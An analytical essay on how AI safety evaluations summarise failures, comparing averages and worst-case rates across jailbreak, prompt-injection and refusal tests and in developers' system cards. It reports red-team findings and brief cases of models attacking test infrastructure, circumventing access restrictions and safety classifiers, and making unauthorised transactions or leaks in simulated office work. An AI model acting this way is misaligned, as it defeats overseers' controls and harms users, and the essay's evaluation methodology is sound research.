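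The attacker changed along with the setting, although VentureBeat described these results as the "same attack" moved from one setting to the other. Anthropic and Gray Swan built a stronger attacker because the original had already failed against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking in the graphical setting. In that setting, the original attacker also had a 0% success rate against Opus 4.6 with extended thinking. When Opus 4.6 ran without extended thinking, the original attacker reached 7.14% of goals, or one in 14, within 200 attempts.

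Most of the rise from 0% to 78.6% therefore seems to come from the stronger attacker. Anthropic does not report that attacker's success rate in coding, so the rate there may also be above 0%. But Anthropic expects attacks to succeed less often in real use, because the test uses simplified scenarios in which the model can always find the injected instructions.

Results for an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, are better evidence that the setting matters. Extended thinking reduced the success rate of a single attempt from 31.6% to 18.3% in coding, but raised it from 19.0% to 41.8% in the graphical setting. A developer who averaged the two settings would see the rate rise from 25% to 30% and might turn extended thinking off everywhere, although it helps in coding.

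Refusal training can have the same weakness. In Anthropic's newer tests, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were more susceptible to misuse when operating a graphical interface. In some cases they knowingly gave small amounts of help with efforts to develop chemical weapons. In such cases the user makes the harmful request openly, so the failure is in the model's own refusals.

A later model, Claude Opus 5, did better in the browser, where attacks succeeded in none of 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In a more general test by Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample, zero successes would still be compatible with an attack success rate of up to 2.3%, so the two results do not necessarily conflict.

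### Topics and languages

Averages over topics hide larger differences than the overall comparison between models. Across persuasion and tree search, Franco found these weak spots among 55 topics:

| Model | All topics | Its worst topic |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 5.76% | 26.7% (phishing and ransomware) |
| Fable 5 | 2.72% | 21.7% (misinformation) |
| Fable 5.1 | 8.19% | 45.6% (psychological manipulation) |

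The worst of 55 topics will look bad partly by chance, and some topics had as few as 28 requests, but chance could hardly turn 8% into 46% even in a topic that small. The weak spots also differ between models. On requests about developing software exploits, attacks succeeded 21.9% of the time on Opus 4.8 and never on either Fable model. A company that worries mainly about cybercrime would get the weaker model for its purpose if it picked Opus 4.8 over Fable 5.1 because Opus 4.8 has the lower average attack success rate.

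Attack success rates can also move in opposite directions between model versions. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the success rate of tree search on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% to 5.5%, while that of persuasion across all topics rose from 0.42% to 7.63%. The developer may have fixed the known problem and missed a new one, but the attacking model also changed, which may account for part of the rise.

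Testing refusals in several languages is harder, because a model that does not understand a harmful request cannot answer it. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 400 harmful prompts in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, with no jailbreak wording. Native speakers judged a sample of 2,160 answers, about 120 for each combination of model and language. They marked separately whether each answer was harmful and whether the model had understood the prompt.

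| Model | Harmful answers: English | Harmful answers: Yoruba | Harmful answers: Pidgin | Yoruba prompts understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 18% | 41% | 23% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16% | 31% | 31% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13% | 6% | 12% | 92% |
| Aya 101 | 60% | 25% | 48% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 11% | 46% | 8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 13% | 1% | 28% | 8% |

GPT-4o Mini gave more than twice as many harmful answers in Yoruba as in English, and its refusal rate fell from 47% to 1%. Yet the average rate of harmful answers over the six models is 26% in English and 19% in Yoruba, which makes Yoruba look safer. Qwen3 32B appears almost perfectly safe because it understood hardly anything. Only Gemini 2.0 Flash combined a low rate of harmful answers with good comprehension in all three languages.

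Anyanwu and colleagues sensibly recommend publishing comprehension rates beside failure rates, but their own comprehension scores may be unreliable. They report that GPT-4o Mini understood 50% of the English prompts and 72% of the Yoruba ones, which is hard to believe. The model also refused 47% of the English prompts, so the annotators may have counted many of its refusals as failures to understand.

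All six models are old by late-2026 standards, and newer ones probably understand Yoruba better. Whether this makes them safer depends on whether refusal training improves as much as comprehension does. If it doesn't, Qwen3's 1% in Yoruba could rise to around the 28% it had in Pidgin, where it understood 87% of the prompts.

### When the test prompt is the weak spot

The wording of a single request can matter as much as the language it is written in. In late 2023, Scheurer and colleagues published a scenario in which a model works as a stock trader, receives an inside tip and is under pressure to make money. The model should refuse to trade on the tip. Other researchers later wrote 200 paraphrases of the prompt, 50 in each of four length ranges. They ran the original and each paraphrase 100 times on each of several models.

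Llama 3.3 helped with the insider trading in over 85% of runs with the original prompt, but in only 1% of runs with shorter versions. Averaged over the original and 50 short versions, its failure rate would be under 3%. Qwen 3 practically never failed on the much shorter versions, but failed about 30% of the time on the slightly shorter ones. Claude Sonnet 4 refused every time, whatever the wording.

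The researchers suspect that the published prompt got into the training data of newer models and made them more likely to fail on it. The usual worry about published tests is the opposite, that models learn to pass them. Results from Llama 2, an older model, fit this explanation. It failed more often on longer prompts, but its results on the original prompt were no different from those on other prompts of similar length.

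Claude Haiku 3 does not fit that explanation. Its failures also peaked around the length of the original prompt, although its training data end before the scenario became public. A simpler possibility is that the original prompt may just be more effective than the 200 rewordings, because Scheurer and colleagues were looking for a scenario that made a model misbehave and nobody had selected the rewordings for that purpose. The experiment covers one scenario and can't separate these causes.

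The cause of the difference matters less to an evaluator than its size. Llama 3.3 would look almost always unsafe in a test that used only the original prompt, and almost always safe in one that used only short versions. Averaging over many versions could also mislead, because people can easily copy a published prompt and may use it far more often than any one paraphrase.

### If a strong enough attacker always wins

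Someone who prefers averages could accept all of this and still object that the worst-case failure rate is useless for comparing defences, because a sufficiently skilled attacker breaks every model and the rate is therefore always 100%.

Good evidence supports the first half of this objection. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, says the institute found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested. A universal jailbreak is an attack that works on a wide range of harmful requests. The prohibited answers these attacks produced were about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

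Some defences take much longer to break than others. The institute measured how long an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. One took ten minutes and the other over seven hours, about 40 times as long. Both would show a 100% attack success rate in a test that records only whether a strong attacker can succeed.

The expert time needed to break safeguards also varies within a single system. The institute often found safeguards much easier to break on topics other than biology, and some systems answered certain harmful requests without any jailbreak. Breaking the safeguards on open-weight models took very little time, since anyone with a copy of the model can easily remove its refusal training and switch off any separate monitor.

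*State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Xander Davies of the institute, gives a range of about 30 minutes to five hours for recent models from different developers. Davies explains that companies put most of their effort into defending against a subset of requests. A model can therefore look robust in its system card even though people can quickly get it to produce toxic text, which is easier to elicit.

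In 2026, The Decoder reported that the institute had taken six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including tasks in which the model acts as an agent over many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards. Penligent, a security company that summarised OpenAI's system card, reported that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks for the next model, GPT-5.6, in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

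The times of seven hours for biology and six for cyber don't show a trend, because the topics, models and rules about what the attack has to achieve were different. Each figure also seems to describe one successful search, and another expert might have been faster or slower.

Published knowledge affects the measurement even more. The ten-minute result came from a vulnerability that was already public, while the seven-hour result required a new attack. If someone published that new attack, others could repeat it in minutes until the developer blocked it. Expert time therefore measures how long the first attacker needs, and the figure can be out of date as soon as someone publishes the attack.

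Computing power is another possible unit. OpenAI reports spending over 700,000 GPU hours, the equivalent of one A100 chip running for 80 years, on automatic searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. That number shows how hard OpenAI searched, but to measure the strength of the defence, we would also need to know how many jailbreaks the search found and how much computing each took.

Effort fits naturally into the any-attack rule. Instead of allowing unlimited attacks, the evaluator sets a budget B, which may be in attempts, hours or money:

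broken within B = share of items that at least one attack costing B or less can break

The worst-case rate then becomes a curve, which may eventually reach 100% for every model but takes more attempts to get there when the defence is better. Anthropic's graphical test gives two points on this curve for each model. With extended thinking and no safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 28.0% of the time on Opus 4.5 and 17.8% of the time on Opus 4.6. Within 200 attempts, the attacker reached 78.6% of its goals against both. Opus 4.6 is better against an attacker who gets one try, but the test showed no difference between the models against an attacker who gets 200.

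Testers also have to decide how to count defences they fail to break. Suppose a team breaks four systems after one, two, five and eight hours and gives up on a fifth after 40. Leaving out the fifth gives an average of four hours, which ignores the strongest defence. Recording it as 40 hours gives an average of just over 11, which is still too low because breaking it would have taken longer than 40 hours. The median of all five is five hours, however long the fifth would have taken.

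## What do AI developers and reporting standards publish today?

Large developers publish system cards with new models, and most of the safety figures in them are averages. Some figures come with error bars or separate results for each topic, and others show how often an attacker succeeds within a fixed number of tries. How developers present these figures determines how much an outsider can work out about the items on which the model does worst.

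Most of the formats in current use appear in two cards from 2026, Anthropic's for Claude Opus 5 (July) and OpenAI's for GPT-6 Astra (September). Both companies have since released newer models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) introduces one model with two sets of safeguards, so a safety result for it means little unless readers know which set was on. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* lists some later releases as addenda to earlier cards. For example, checking GPT-6.1 Terra requires reading both its addendum and the Astra card.

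### What an error bar covers

Anthropic tested Opus 5 on harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Without a system prompt, 96.34% (± 0.16%) of its replies were harmless, compared with 97.46% (± 0.13%) for the older Opus 4.8. The gap of 1.12 percentage points is more than five times the combined margin of error, so sampling error is very unlikely to explain it. On claude.ai, Opus 5 scored 98.54% and Fable 5 scored 98.51% (both ± 0.14%), which is too close for the test to distinguish them.

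The margin also gives a rough idea of the size of the test. If n answers are independent and a share p of them is harmless, the 95% margin is

margin = 1.96 × √[p(1 − p) / n]

A proportion of 96.34% with a margin of ±0.16 points implies a sample size of about 53,000 if the margin is a 95% interval, or about 14,000 if it is one standard error. The caption does not specify which it is.

Either way, the margin measures how much the average would change if Anthropic drew similar prompts again, not how failures are spread across areas or languages. If prompts are divided equally among the 16 areas and among the seven languages, Opus 5 could have the same average by failing 59% of the time in one area and never in the others, or 26% of the time in one language and never in the others.

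Anthropic explains where most of the shortfall came from. In illegal substances and disordered eating, the model sometimes gave more practical detail than harm reduction called for, such as numeric targets tailored to a user who seemed to have an eating disorder. This explanation is more useful than a narrower margin of error. If these two areas account for the whole gap with Opus 4.8, and all areas are equal in size, their failure rate rose by about nine percentage points on average. Anthropic has a separate section on disordered eating but not on illegal substances. A table of results for each of the 16 areas would make this estimate unnecessary.

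Anthropic's policy experts read the transcripts and found that, in several areas, failures were concentrated in requests framed as mock-ups, fiction or role-play. This could help an engineer look for the cause, but without a published count, nobody outside the company can tell whether those framings account for 60% of the failures or 95%.

The average also pools different settings. Results without a system prompt combine answers with and without extended thinking, while Opus 5 always uses thinking on claude.ai. The 2.2-point improvement on claude.ai may therefore come from both thinking and the system prompt. Thinking made the older Sonnet 4.5 more resistant to prompt injection in coding but less resistant in a graphical interface, so its effect here is hard to predict.

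Anthropic describes Opus 5's refusal rate for harmless requests on claude.ai, 0.47% (± 0.08%), as the best among the models it compared. Fable 5's rate was practically the same, at 0.49% (± 0.07%), and the difference is smaller than either margin of error.

OpenAI reports jailbreak results separately for biology, violence and cybersecurity, with intervals that it labels as 95%. The tests use a fixed set of prompts that attacking models wrote to get past earlier GPT models. OpenAI acknowledges that this lowers the older models' scores, but the effect on the comparison with newer models can be larger than the intervals indicate.

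Suppose an old model and a new one are equally robust, each failing on a tenth of all prompts, and their failures are independent. On a test made up only of prompts that the old model failed, the old model will score 0% and the new one about 90%. Half of Astra's test prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. Including these prompts helps check whether Astra learned to resist only the attackers it trained against, but it does not remove the bias against older models.

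### Perfect scores

On single requests about child safety, Opus 5 scored 100.00%, with no margin of error listed, and Sonnet 5 scored 99.95% (± 0.05%). The formula above gives a margin of zero when a test finds no failures, which is probably why none is listed for Opus 5. The formula also works badly near 0% or 100%. For example, in the same table, Fable 5 refused 0.12% (± 0.15%) of harmless requests on claude.ai, a range that includes negative rates.

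The rule of three would give an upper limit on Opus 5's failure rate if we knew the number of prompts. Judging by Sonnet 5's margin, its test had about 7,700 answers if the margin is a 95% interval, or 2,000 if it is a standard error. If Opus 5 took the same test, the limit would be 0.04% with 7,700 answers or 0.15% with 2,000. These limits assume that every answer is an independent trial. But if Anthropic translated each prompt into all seven languages and ran it with thinking on and off, 7,700 answers would come from 550 distinct prompts, and the limit would be about 0.5%. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the number of distinct prompts.

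A perfect score on single requests is also weak evidence about longer conversations on the same topic:

| Opus 5 without a system prompt | Single requests: harmless replies | Conversations: appropriate throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Child safety | 100.00% | 86% (± 4%) |
| Suicide and self-harm | 99.28% (± 0.20%) | 69% (± 9%) |

The two columns use different standards, so the drop does not come only from the length of the conversation. A harmless reply can still be inappropriate, for instance if it is too long for someone in distress. But some failures were serious. When a simulated user asked for research on how groomers operate, Opus 5 assumed the request was well-meant and described tactics in detail. It refused only when later messages made the bad intent clearer. With the claude.ai system prompt, the conversation scores rose to 99% and 90%.

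OpenAI measured a violation rate of zero for Astra in several tests of whether the model respects limits on what it may do. In one, the model had to solve very hard hacking exercises but was not supposed to attack the surrounding test infrastructure, which contained an easier target. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on this target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI's launch post gives 48% and 0% for what appears to be the same test, perhaps averaged over several effort levels.

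The card warns that observing no attacks in this test does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real use. OpenAI expanded on this limitation six days after release. The strength of the evidence also depends on the number of runs. Astra solved the assigned exercise in 1.3% of runs, so there must have been at least 75. Zero attacks in 75 runs would be compatible with a true attack rate of up to 3.9%.

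A larger test would lower that limit but would not address OpenAI's main concern, that the exercise had only two planted targets and unusually hard problems. A model could leave both targets alone in every run and still cross a different kind of boundary. Another test included warnings, such as denied access, in ordinary office work. Astra tried to get around them in 19% of runs and Sol in 64%.

Singh collected claims of zero or near-zero events from developers' reports and found that they count different things. In one of these claims, from the January 2025 system card for o3-mini, OpenAI reported 0 successes in 10 attempts at a task involving the protein-folding system AlphaFold. That result is compatible with a success rate of up to 26%. A success here would show a capability rather than a safety failure, but the same calculation applies to both.

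### Messages, conversations and attempts

Even figures above zero are hard to compare if developers count different units. OpenAI and Anthropic both use simulated users to test how their models handle conversations about mental health. OpenAI reports the share of the model's messages that follow its policy, while Anthropic reports the share of conversations in which every reply was appropriate.

Suppose each conversation contains 20 replies and 69% of conversations have no bad ones. If the other 31% contain one bad reply each, 98.5% of all replies are good, but if every reply in them is bad, only 69% are. A model with 69% of its conversations free of bad replies could therefore score anywhere from 69% to 98.5% by OpenAI's method, which counts individual replies, even with the same definition of a bad reply. Counting replies also favours models that fail rarely within each conversation, although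 one bad reply may be enough to harm a user.

OpenAI reports results for prompt injections hidden in outside material as an average over individual queries to the model. The share handled safely rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so successful attacks became about 18 times rarer. But an agent may make many queries during one job. If it met an injection in each of 50 queries, and every injection had the same independent chance of working, the chance of at least one success would be 10% at the later rate, compared with 85% at the earlier rate.

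Users can also try to override a developer's instructions directly. Astra resisted 99.99% of those attempts, and OpenAI considers this test saturated, meaning scores are too close to the maximum to show further progress. Rounding matters a lot at this level, because 99.99% could mean one failure in 6,700 or one in 20,000.

OpenAI has dropped two older injection tests because recent models saturated them. This is reasonable for ranking models by their averages but less so for finding the remaining failures, because a saturated test can still show which few items models fail and whether a new model fails items that earlier ones passed.

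Gray Swan used a different unit when it tested Astra with 1,810 selected injection attacks. It estimated the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed, averaged over the harmful actions the attackers wanted. The result was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol. Astra's result is consistent with an average success rate per attempt anywhere from 0.6%, if all the actions are equally easy to cause, to 8.5%, if attempts always succeed for some actions and never for the others. OpenAI narrows this range with a chart that also shows results for one and ten attempts.

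The 8.5% figure combines coding, other tool use and computer use, so readers could miss a difference like the one between coding and graphical tasks for Opus 4.6. Comparing it with the 2.0% that Opus 5 scored after 15 attempts in a Gray Swan test is of little use unless both models faced the same attacks.

### Attackers with a budget

OpenAI's "worst-case defender success rate" contains more information than most averages because it is a curve. If attempts are independent, it is H(n), the share of items that have not failed after n attempts. Its first two points are enough to calculate how much failure rates vary between items:

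variance of the failure rates = H(2) − H(1)²

For example, suppose a model withstands one attempt 90% of the time and two attempts 88% of the time. If every item failed 10% of the time, the model would withstand two attempts only 81% of the time. The variance across items is therefore 0.88 − 0.81 = 0.07, which gives a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points. An outsider can tell from the curve that failures are concentrated on some items, but not which ones.

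OpenAI's attackers adapt to the model's answers, so their attempts may not be independent and the calculation is only a rough guide. OpenAI tested the model with different attackers from those used in training, which makes the result more convincing.

Anthropic tested Opus 5's cyber safeguards with an automated attacker that could call the model up to 400 times per task. The attacker learned when the safeguards had blocked it and could return to an earlier point to try something else. Each task had a goal that software could verify, such as encrypting a victim's files and sending the key to the attacker. Checking goals with software avoids the disagreements between judges that affect tests of harmful text. Anthropic describes the success rate as very low and similar to Fable 5's.

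Three outside companies then attacked the safeguards on an earlier version of the model:

| Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | about 100 hours | Completed one task with prompts written for that task; found no new universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | about 16 hours, plus an automated attacker | Completed none of the tasks |
| Gray Swan | 150 automated attempts per task | Completed none of the tasks |

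These results are more informative than a statement that testers found no universal jailbreak, because they show how hard the testers looked. Sixteen hours is not very long, given that an expert at the UK AI Security Institute needed about seven hours to break another company's biology safeguards. A hundred hours is better evidence, though how much better depends on the testers' skill and whether they had ever broken a comparable system.

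If the attempts were independent, Gray Swan's 150 failures would limit the success rate on each task to about 2%, but only for that attacker. Trajectory Labs completed a task, so the automated attacker missed at least one gap. We would need the number of tasks to turn that success into a failure rate, and the rate would still depend on how many hours Trajectory Labs spent on each one.

### Separate rates for each kind of harm

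The most detailed breakdown in the Astra card covers simulated office work, in which the model operates email, messaging and sales software. OpenAI made the instructions ambiguous and the permissions complicated, but left a safe way to complete every task. It then measured how often each kind of harm occurred, with and without a policy telling the model when to ask the user for confirmation:

| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Astra, no policy | Astra with policy |
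|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Leaks of private data | 14.1% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised messages | 12.9% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Weakened security | 8.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Destructive actions | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Disrupted services | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Circumvented restrictions | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

OpenAI notes that the policy reduced the overall rate further. For Astra, the improvement came mainly from transactions, while leaks and disrupted services became slightly more common. A company that handles medical records would care more about the leaks than the overall rate. But the table has no confidence intervals or task counts, so the rise from 4.3% to 4.5% may be chance.

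Readers can also weight the rows by their own view of severity, for example by counting a deleted database as a hundred times worse than an unwanted email. They can't do this with the overall rate. The table does not show how failures are spread over the tasks within each row.

OpenAI also reports severity in a simulation of its own employees' coding work. Astra received about 53% fewer flags at severity 3 or above than Sol did on the same tasks. OpenAI could therefore list the tasks on which Astra did worse, but the published comparison gives only the net change.

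Anthropic monitors real use of its models inside the company. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, it found Opus 5 trying to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions or, more rarely, trying to access a service illegitimately. The number of incidents depends on how much the staff use the model, and ten million completions could include up to a thousand incidents. Anthropic writes that in all of them the model was trying to complete the user's task, not pursuing a goal of its own.

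### What standards ask for

System cards grew out of model cards, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. Mitchell and her colleagues asked developers to report results separately for each relevant group and for combinations of groups, with confidence intervals where possible. For Anthropic's test of harmful requests, this would mean a result for each of the 16 policy areas, each of the seven languages and all 112 combinations. The pooled rate in the Opus 5 card is much less detailed, although Anthropic must have the data for the full breakdown.

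If 53,000 answers were spread evenly across a table of 112 cells, each cell would have about 470. A cell with no failures would still be compatible with a true failure rate of 0.6%, and chance would make the worst cell look worse than it is. Reporting a confidence interval for each cell would show this uncertainty.

Official guidance is less specific about breaking down results. The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 by the US standards agency NIST, recommends measures of uncertainty alongside test results and mentions the option of separate results for different segments of the data. Singh points out that the framework also calls for monitoring after release, and that the EU's AI Act requires such monitoring for high-risk systems.

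Developers of the most capable models who sign the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to send regulators a report on each model, with the results of relevant evaluations and an account of how they ran and scored them. They may express their estimate of a risk as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution, so they can choose a summary that hides the worst cases.

The code also requires at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These help a regulator understand what the test looked like but are a poor way to find rare failures. If the model fails on 1% of items, five random samples contain a failure only about 5% of the time. Developers must also supply any record that matters for understanding a risk. This requirement is more useful for finding rare failures, but it relies on the developer to recognise them.

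STREAM, a standard that Tegan McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It asks developers to explain what each test measures, how they ran it and how the result affected their decisions. Developers often leave out the last of these. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviewed a biology exercise in which teams of experts worked with Anthropic's newest model. No team's report had so far scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed that the model did not cross Anthropic's next risk threshold, but wanted to know what score would have counted as crossing it.

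In that exercise, Anthropic looked at the best result any team achieved, because a single capable team could cause a disaster. The same reasoning applies to safeguards, since the average share of refused requests is a poor summary of the risk if a single working recipe for a weapon is dangerous. Yet Anthropic reports its headline result for harmful requests as an average, and STREAM covers what a model can do, not how well its safeguards work.

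Academic benchmarks rarely report more than averages. HarmBench, a widely used 2024 benchmark, compares 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences. Its main table gives the average success rate for each pairing, so we can find the strongest attack on each model but not the share of requests for which at least one attack succeeded. Calculating that share requires results for each request, which the proposals for publishing item-level data would make available.

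## When is the average the right number, and when does a worst-case figure mislead?

Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests, spread at random over 100 kinds, and has a mean failure rate of 1%. Then

expected incidents = number of requests × mean failure rate

which comes to 10,000. As with models A and B earlier, it makes no difference whether the failures are spread evenly or all fall on one kind of request. Each request has a 1% chance of failing either way, so even the odds of an unusually bad million are the same. If every incident does the same harm and the harms add up, the mean is all a developer needs to choose between models.

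When the goal is to minimize total incidents, a worst-case figure can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose one model has a mean failure rate of 0.5%, with half of its failures coming from one kind of request that fails 25% of the time. Another model fails 1% of the time on every kind of request. Over a million requests, the first model would cause 5,000 incidents and the second 10,000, but the first would look far less safe if the two were judged by their worst kind of request.

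### Matching the test to real use

People don't send every kind of request equally often. If w_i is item i's share of the requests in use, then

expected incidents = number of requests × (w_1 p_1 + … + w_n p_n)

The sum in brackets equals the plain mean plus n times the covariance of w and p across items. So the plain mean is right as long as items that fail often are no more popular than the others, even if the test doesn't match real use exactly.

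Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks and recommend weighting failure rates in this way. As an example, they took refusal rates for Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, from a benchmark called AIR 2024. They estimated how common each kind of request is from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations:

| Category | Refused in the test | Share of real queries | Expected failures per 100,000 queries |
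|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 153 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 901 |

The last column multiplies the share of requests not refused by the share of real queries. Yu and colleagues print the equivalent of 1,150 for violence and 120 for sexual content. These two figures do not follow from their formula and may be in the wrong rows. Using the plain mean of the four failure rates, 10.4%, would give 720 failures instead of 1,063, because the model fails more often than average on by far the most common category.

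Even the weighted figure is accurate only if real queries in a category are as harmful as the test prompts. Many people who ask about violence are probably writing a novel or studying a war, so the true number of harmful answers is likely lower.

The assumption that all failures are equally harmful is harder to defend. It implies that reducing failures on sexual content by 1%, which prevents nine incidents per 100,000 queries, is better than eliminating failures on self-harm, which prevents one. Hardly anyone would choose the first. A developer who relies on the average therefore needs to weight it by severity as well as by use, but only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels.

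### Where the argument fails

A test average stops predicting the failure rate in real use when attackers choose the items that work. Suppose 1% of the million requests come from people who know the one kind on which a model always fails. All 10,000 of their requests succeed, and the other 990,000 requests still produce 9,900 incidents, so the total rises from 10,000 to 19,900. A model that fails 1% of the time on every kind of request would still cause 10,000. Finding the weak item takes effort, which may deter many people until somebody publishes it.

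Repeated failures also may not each add the same harm. If the 100 kinds of request are for 100 different weapon designs, most of the damage from each design comes the first time it leaks, because whoever receives it can pass it on. After a million requests, the model with evenly spread failures has almost certainly leaked all 100 designs, while the model that fails on only one kind has leaked one design 10,000 times. The two models have the same mean, and the first has the lower maximum (1% against 100%), but the second is much safer unless its one design is worse than the other 99 together. The number of designs that leak at least once is a better guide here than the mean or the maximum.

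If only one of the 100 requests could lead to a catastrophe, the developer needs the failure rate for that request. An average over the other 99 doesn't measure that rate, and the maximum may not either, because it could come from a request for an insulting joke.

The average is also the wrong number when each person has a separate claim to protection. Suppose 1,000 people ask a company to delete their data, and unlearning works completely for 999 of them and not at all for the last. The mean failure rate is 0.1%, but the person whose data remains gains nothing from the other 999 deletions. The same is true of the people whose records are most exposed in the privacy attacks of Aerni and colleagues, who gain nothing from the protection of other people's records.

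### Easy items and items that do not belong

The company in this example could halve its failure rate by deleting the data of another 1,000 people. Lowering the rate is even easier in a test of refusals. If a model always fails on five of 100 items, adding 400 requests that it already refuses lowers its mean failure rate from 5% to 1% without changing the model.

Some tail summaries have the same weakness. CVaR over the worst 5% falls from 100% to 20%, because the worst 5% now contains 25 items and only five of them fail. The maximum and the number of failing items stay the same. Testing every version of a model on the same items solves this problem for comparisons over time, but it doesn't help a reader compare tests from two laboratories.

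Tests can also include prompts that a model should answer. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts and found that models complied with 31% to 52% of them without any jailbreak. In some categories, such as adult content, the rate reached 80% to 94%. One of the prompts asks for tips on using adult dating apps, which no reasonable reading of a provider's policy prohibits. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they judged that one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. The original study had reported its highest success rates against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in this category.

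Such items raise the mean somewhat, but they can fill a list of worst items, because a well-behaved model should answer them every time. Someone therefore has to read the worst items before anyone draws conclusions from them.

### Bigger tests find worse items

The maximum also depends on how many items the tester tries. Suppose failure rates follow the Beta distribution from the earlier examples, which has a mean of 1%. In a typical test of 100 items, the worst item has a true failure rate of about 7%. With 1,000 items it is about 11%, and with 10,000 about 15%, so a laboratory that tests more thoroughly will report a worse maximum for the same model.

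A quantile or CVaR at a fixed percentage avoids this problem because the quantity it estimates doesn't depend on the size of the test. Alternatively, the laboratory with the larger test can draw many random subsets the size of the smaller test, find the maximum in each, and report the typical value.

Noise can make one item look worse than the rest even when all are equally likely to fail. If 200 items each have a true failure rate of 5% and a tester takes 20 answers to each, the worst item will show four failures (20%) in about 56% of such tests and five (25%) in another 34%. A developer might spend a week looking for the cause of an apparent weakness that arose by chance.

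The simplest remedy is to retest the items that looked worst. An item with a true failure rate of 5% should fail once on average in 20 new answers. The new estimate should exclude the original answers, because five failures in the first 20 and one in the next 20 combine to a rate of 15%. Retesting the ten worst items with 200 new answers each takes 2,000 answers, half as many as the original test.

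If more answers are too expensive, the tester can shrink each estimate towards the mean by fitting a Beta distribution to all the items:

estimate for an item = (α + its failures) / (α + β + its answers)

When all 200 items have a true failure rate of 5%, the observed rates vary about as much as they would by chance alone. The fit then gives very large values for α and β, and every estimate is close to 5%.

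Shrinkage works less well when a few items really do fail far more often than the rest. Suppose one item always fails and the other 199 fail 5% of the time. Fitting a beta distribution to the mean and variance gives an α of about 0.6 and a β of about 10. The estimated failure rate is then only 67% for the bad item, and 18% for an ordinary item that happens to fail five times. Retesting would easily distinguish the two items without any assumption about the shape of the distribution.

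Even a confirmed failure may be weak evidence that a model is unsafe. Kaur compares two possible failure rates, one half as high as the other. If the higher rate is above about 0.27%, exactly one failure in 520 prompts is more likely under the lower rate. A report that testers found a jailbreak therefore means little without the number of attempts.

### When the judge is wrong

Retesting does not help if the judge makes the same mistake again. Judge errors affect averages too, but the effect on worst-case figures can be much larger. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000. This adds 0.01 percentage points to the mean failure rate of a perfectly safe model. If a tester takes 10,000 answers per item and counts an item as failed after one flag, the share of safe items that appear to fail is

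1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 = 63%

Errors as rare as this could produce many of the single failures in tests like Angell and colleagues'. If an item counts as failing only after two flags, the share of safe items wrongly counted as failing drops to 26%, and requiring five flags lowers it to 0.4%. But an item that truly fails once in 10,000 tries would reach five flags only about 5% of the time. Reading the flagged answers misses fewer real failures than requiring more flags, though it takes more work.

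Missed failures have the opposite effect. A judge that misses half of all harmful answers halves the mean, but it will almost certainly still flag at least one answer on an item with ten harmful ones, provided its mistakes are independent.

Nguyen and colleagues found that judges can differ widely. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B without any jailbreak. With one answer per request, all three judges reported no successes. With 100 answers per request, a search for refusal phrases counted 100% of the requests as successful, a fine-tuned classifier counted 80%, and a language model with written criteria counted 50%. One researcher read the answers without formal criteria and put the figure at about 42%. Some of the "successes" were incoherent text that contained no refusal.

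In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), researchers attacked four open models with 100 harmful requests, and human annotators labelled 6,642 answers that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful. The annotators rated 1,437 (22%) as harmful and 5,205 (78%) as harmless, though the paper's text swaps the two percentages. Four other judges were right little more than half the time on a balanced selection of these answers.

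The paper concludes that judges are only slightly better than a coin flip in adversarial tests. That conclusion is too strong, because the sample includes only answers that one judge had already flagged. Most of the output is plain refusals, which the sample leaves out and judges usually get right. But the flagged answers are the ones that determine whether a request counts as broken, so the finding is still a serious problem for any-of-k rates.

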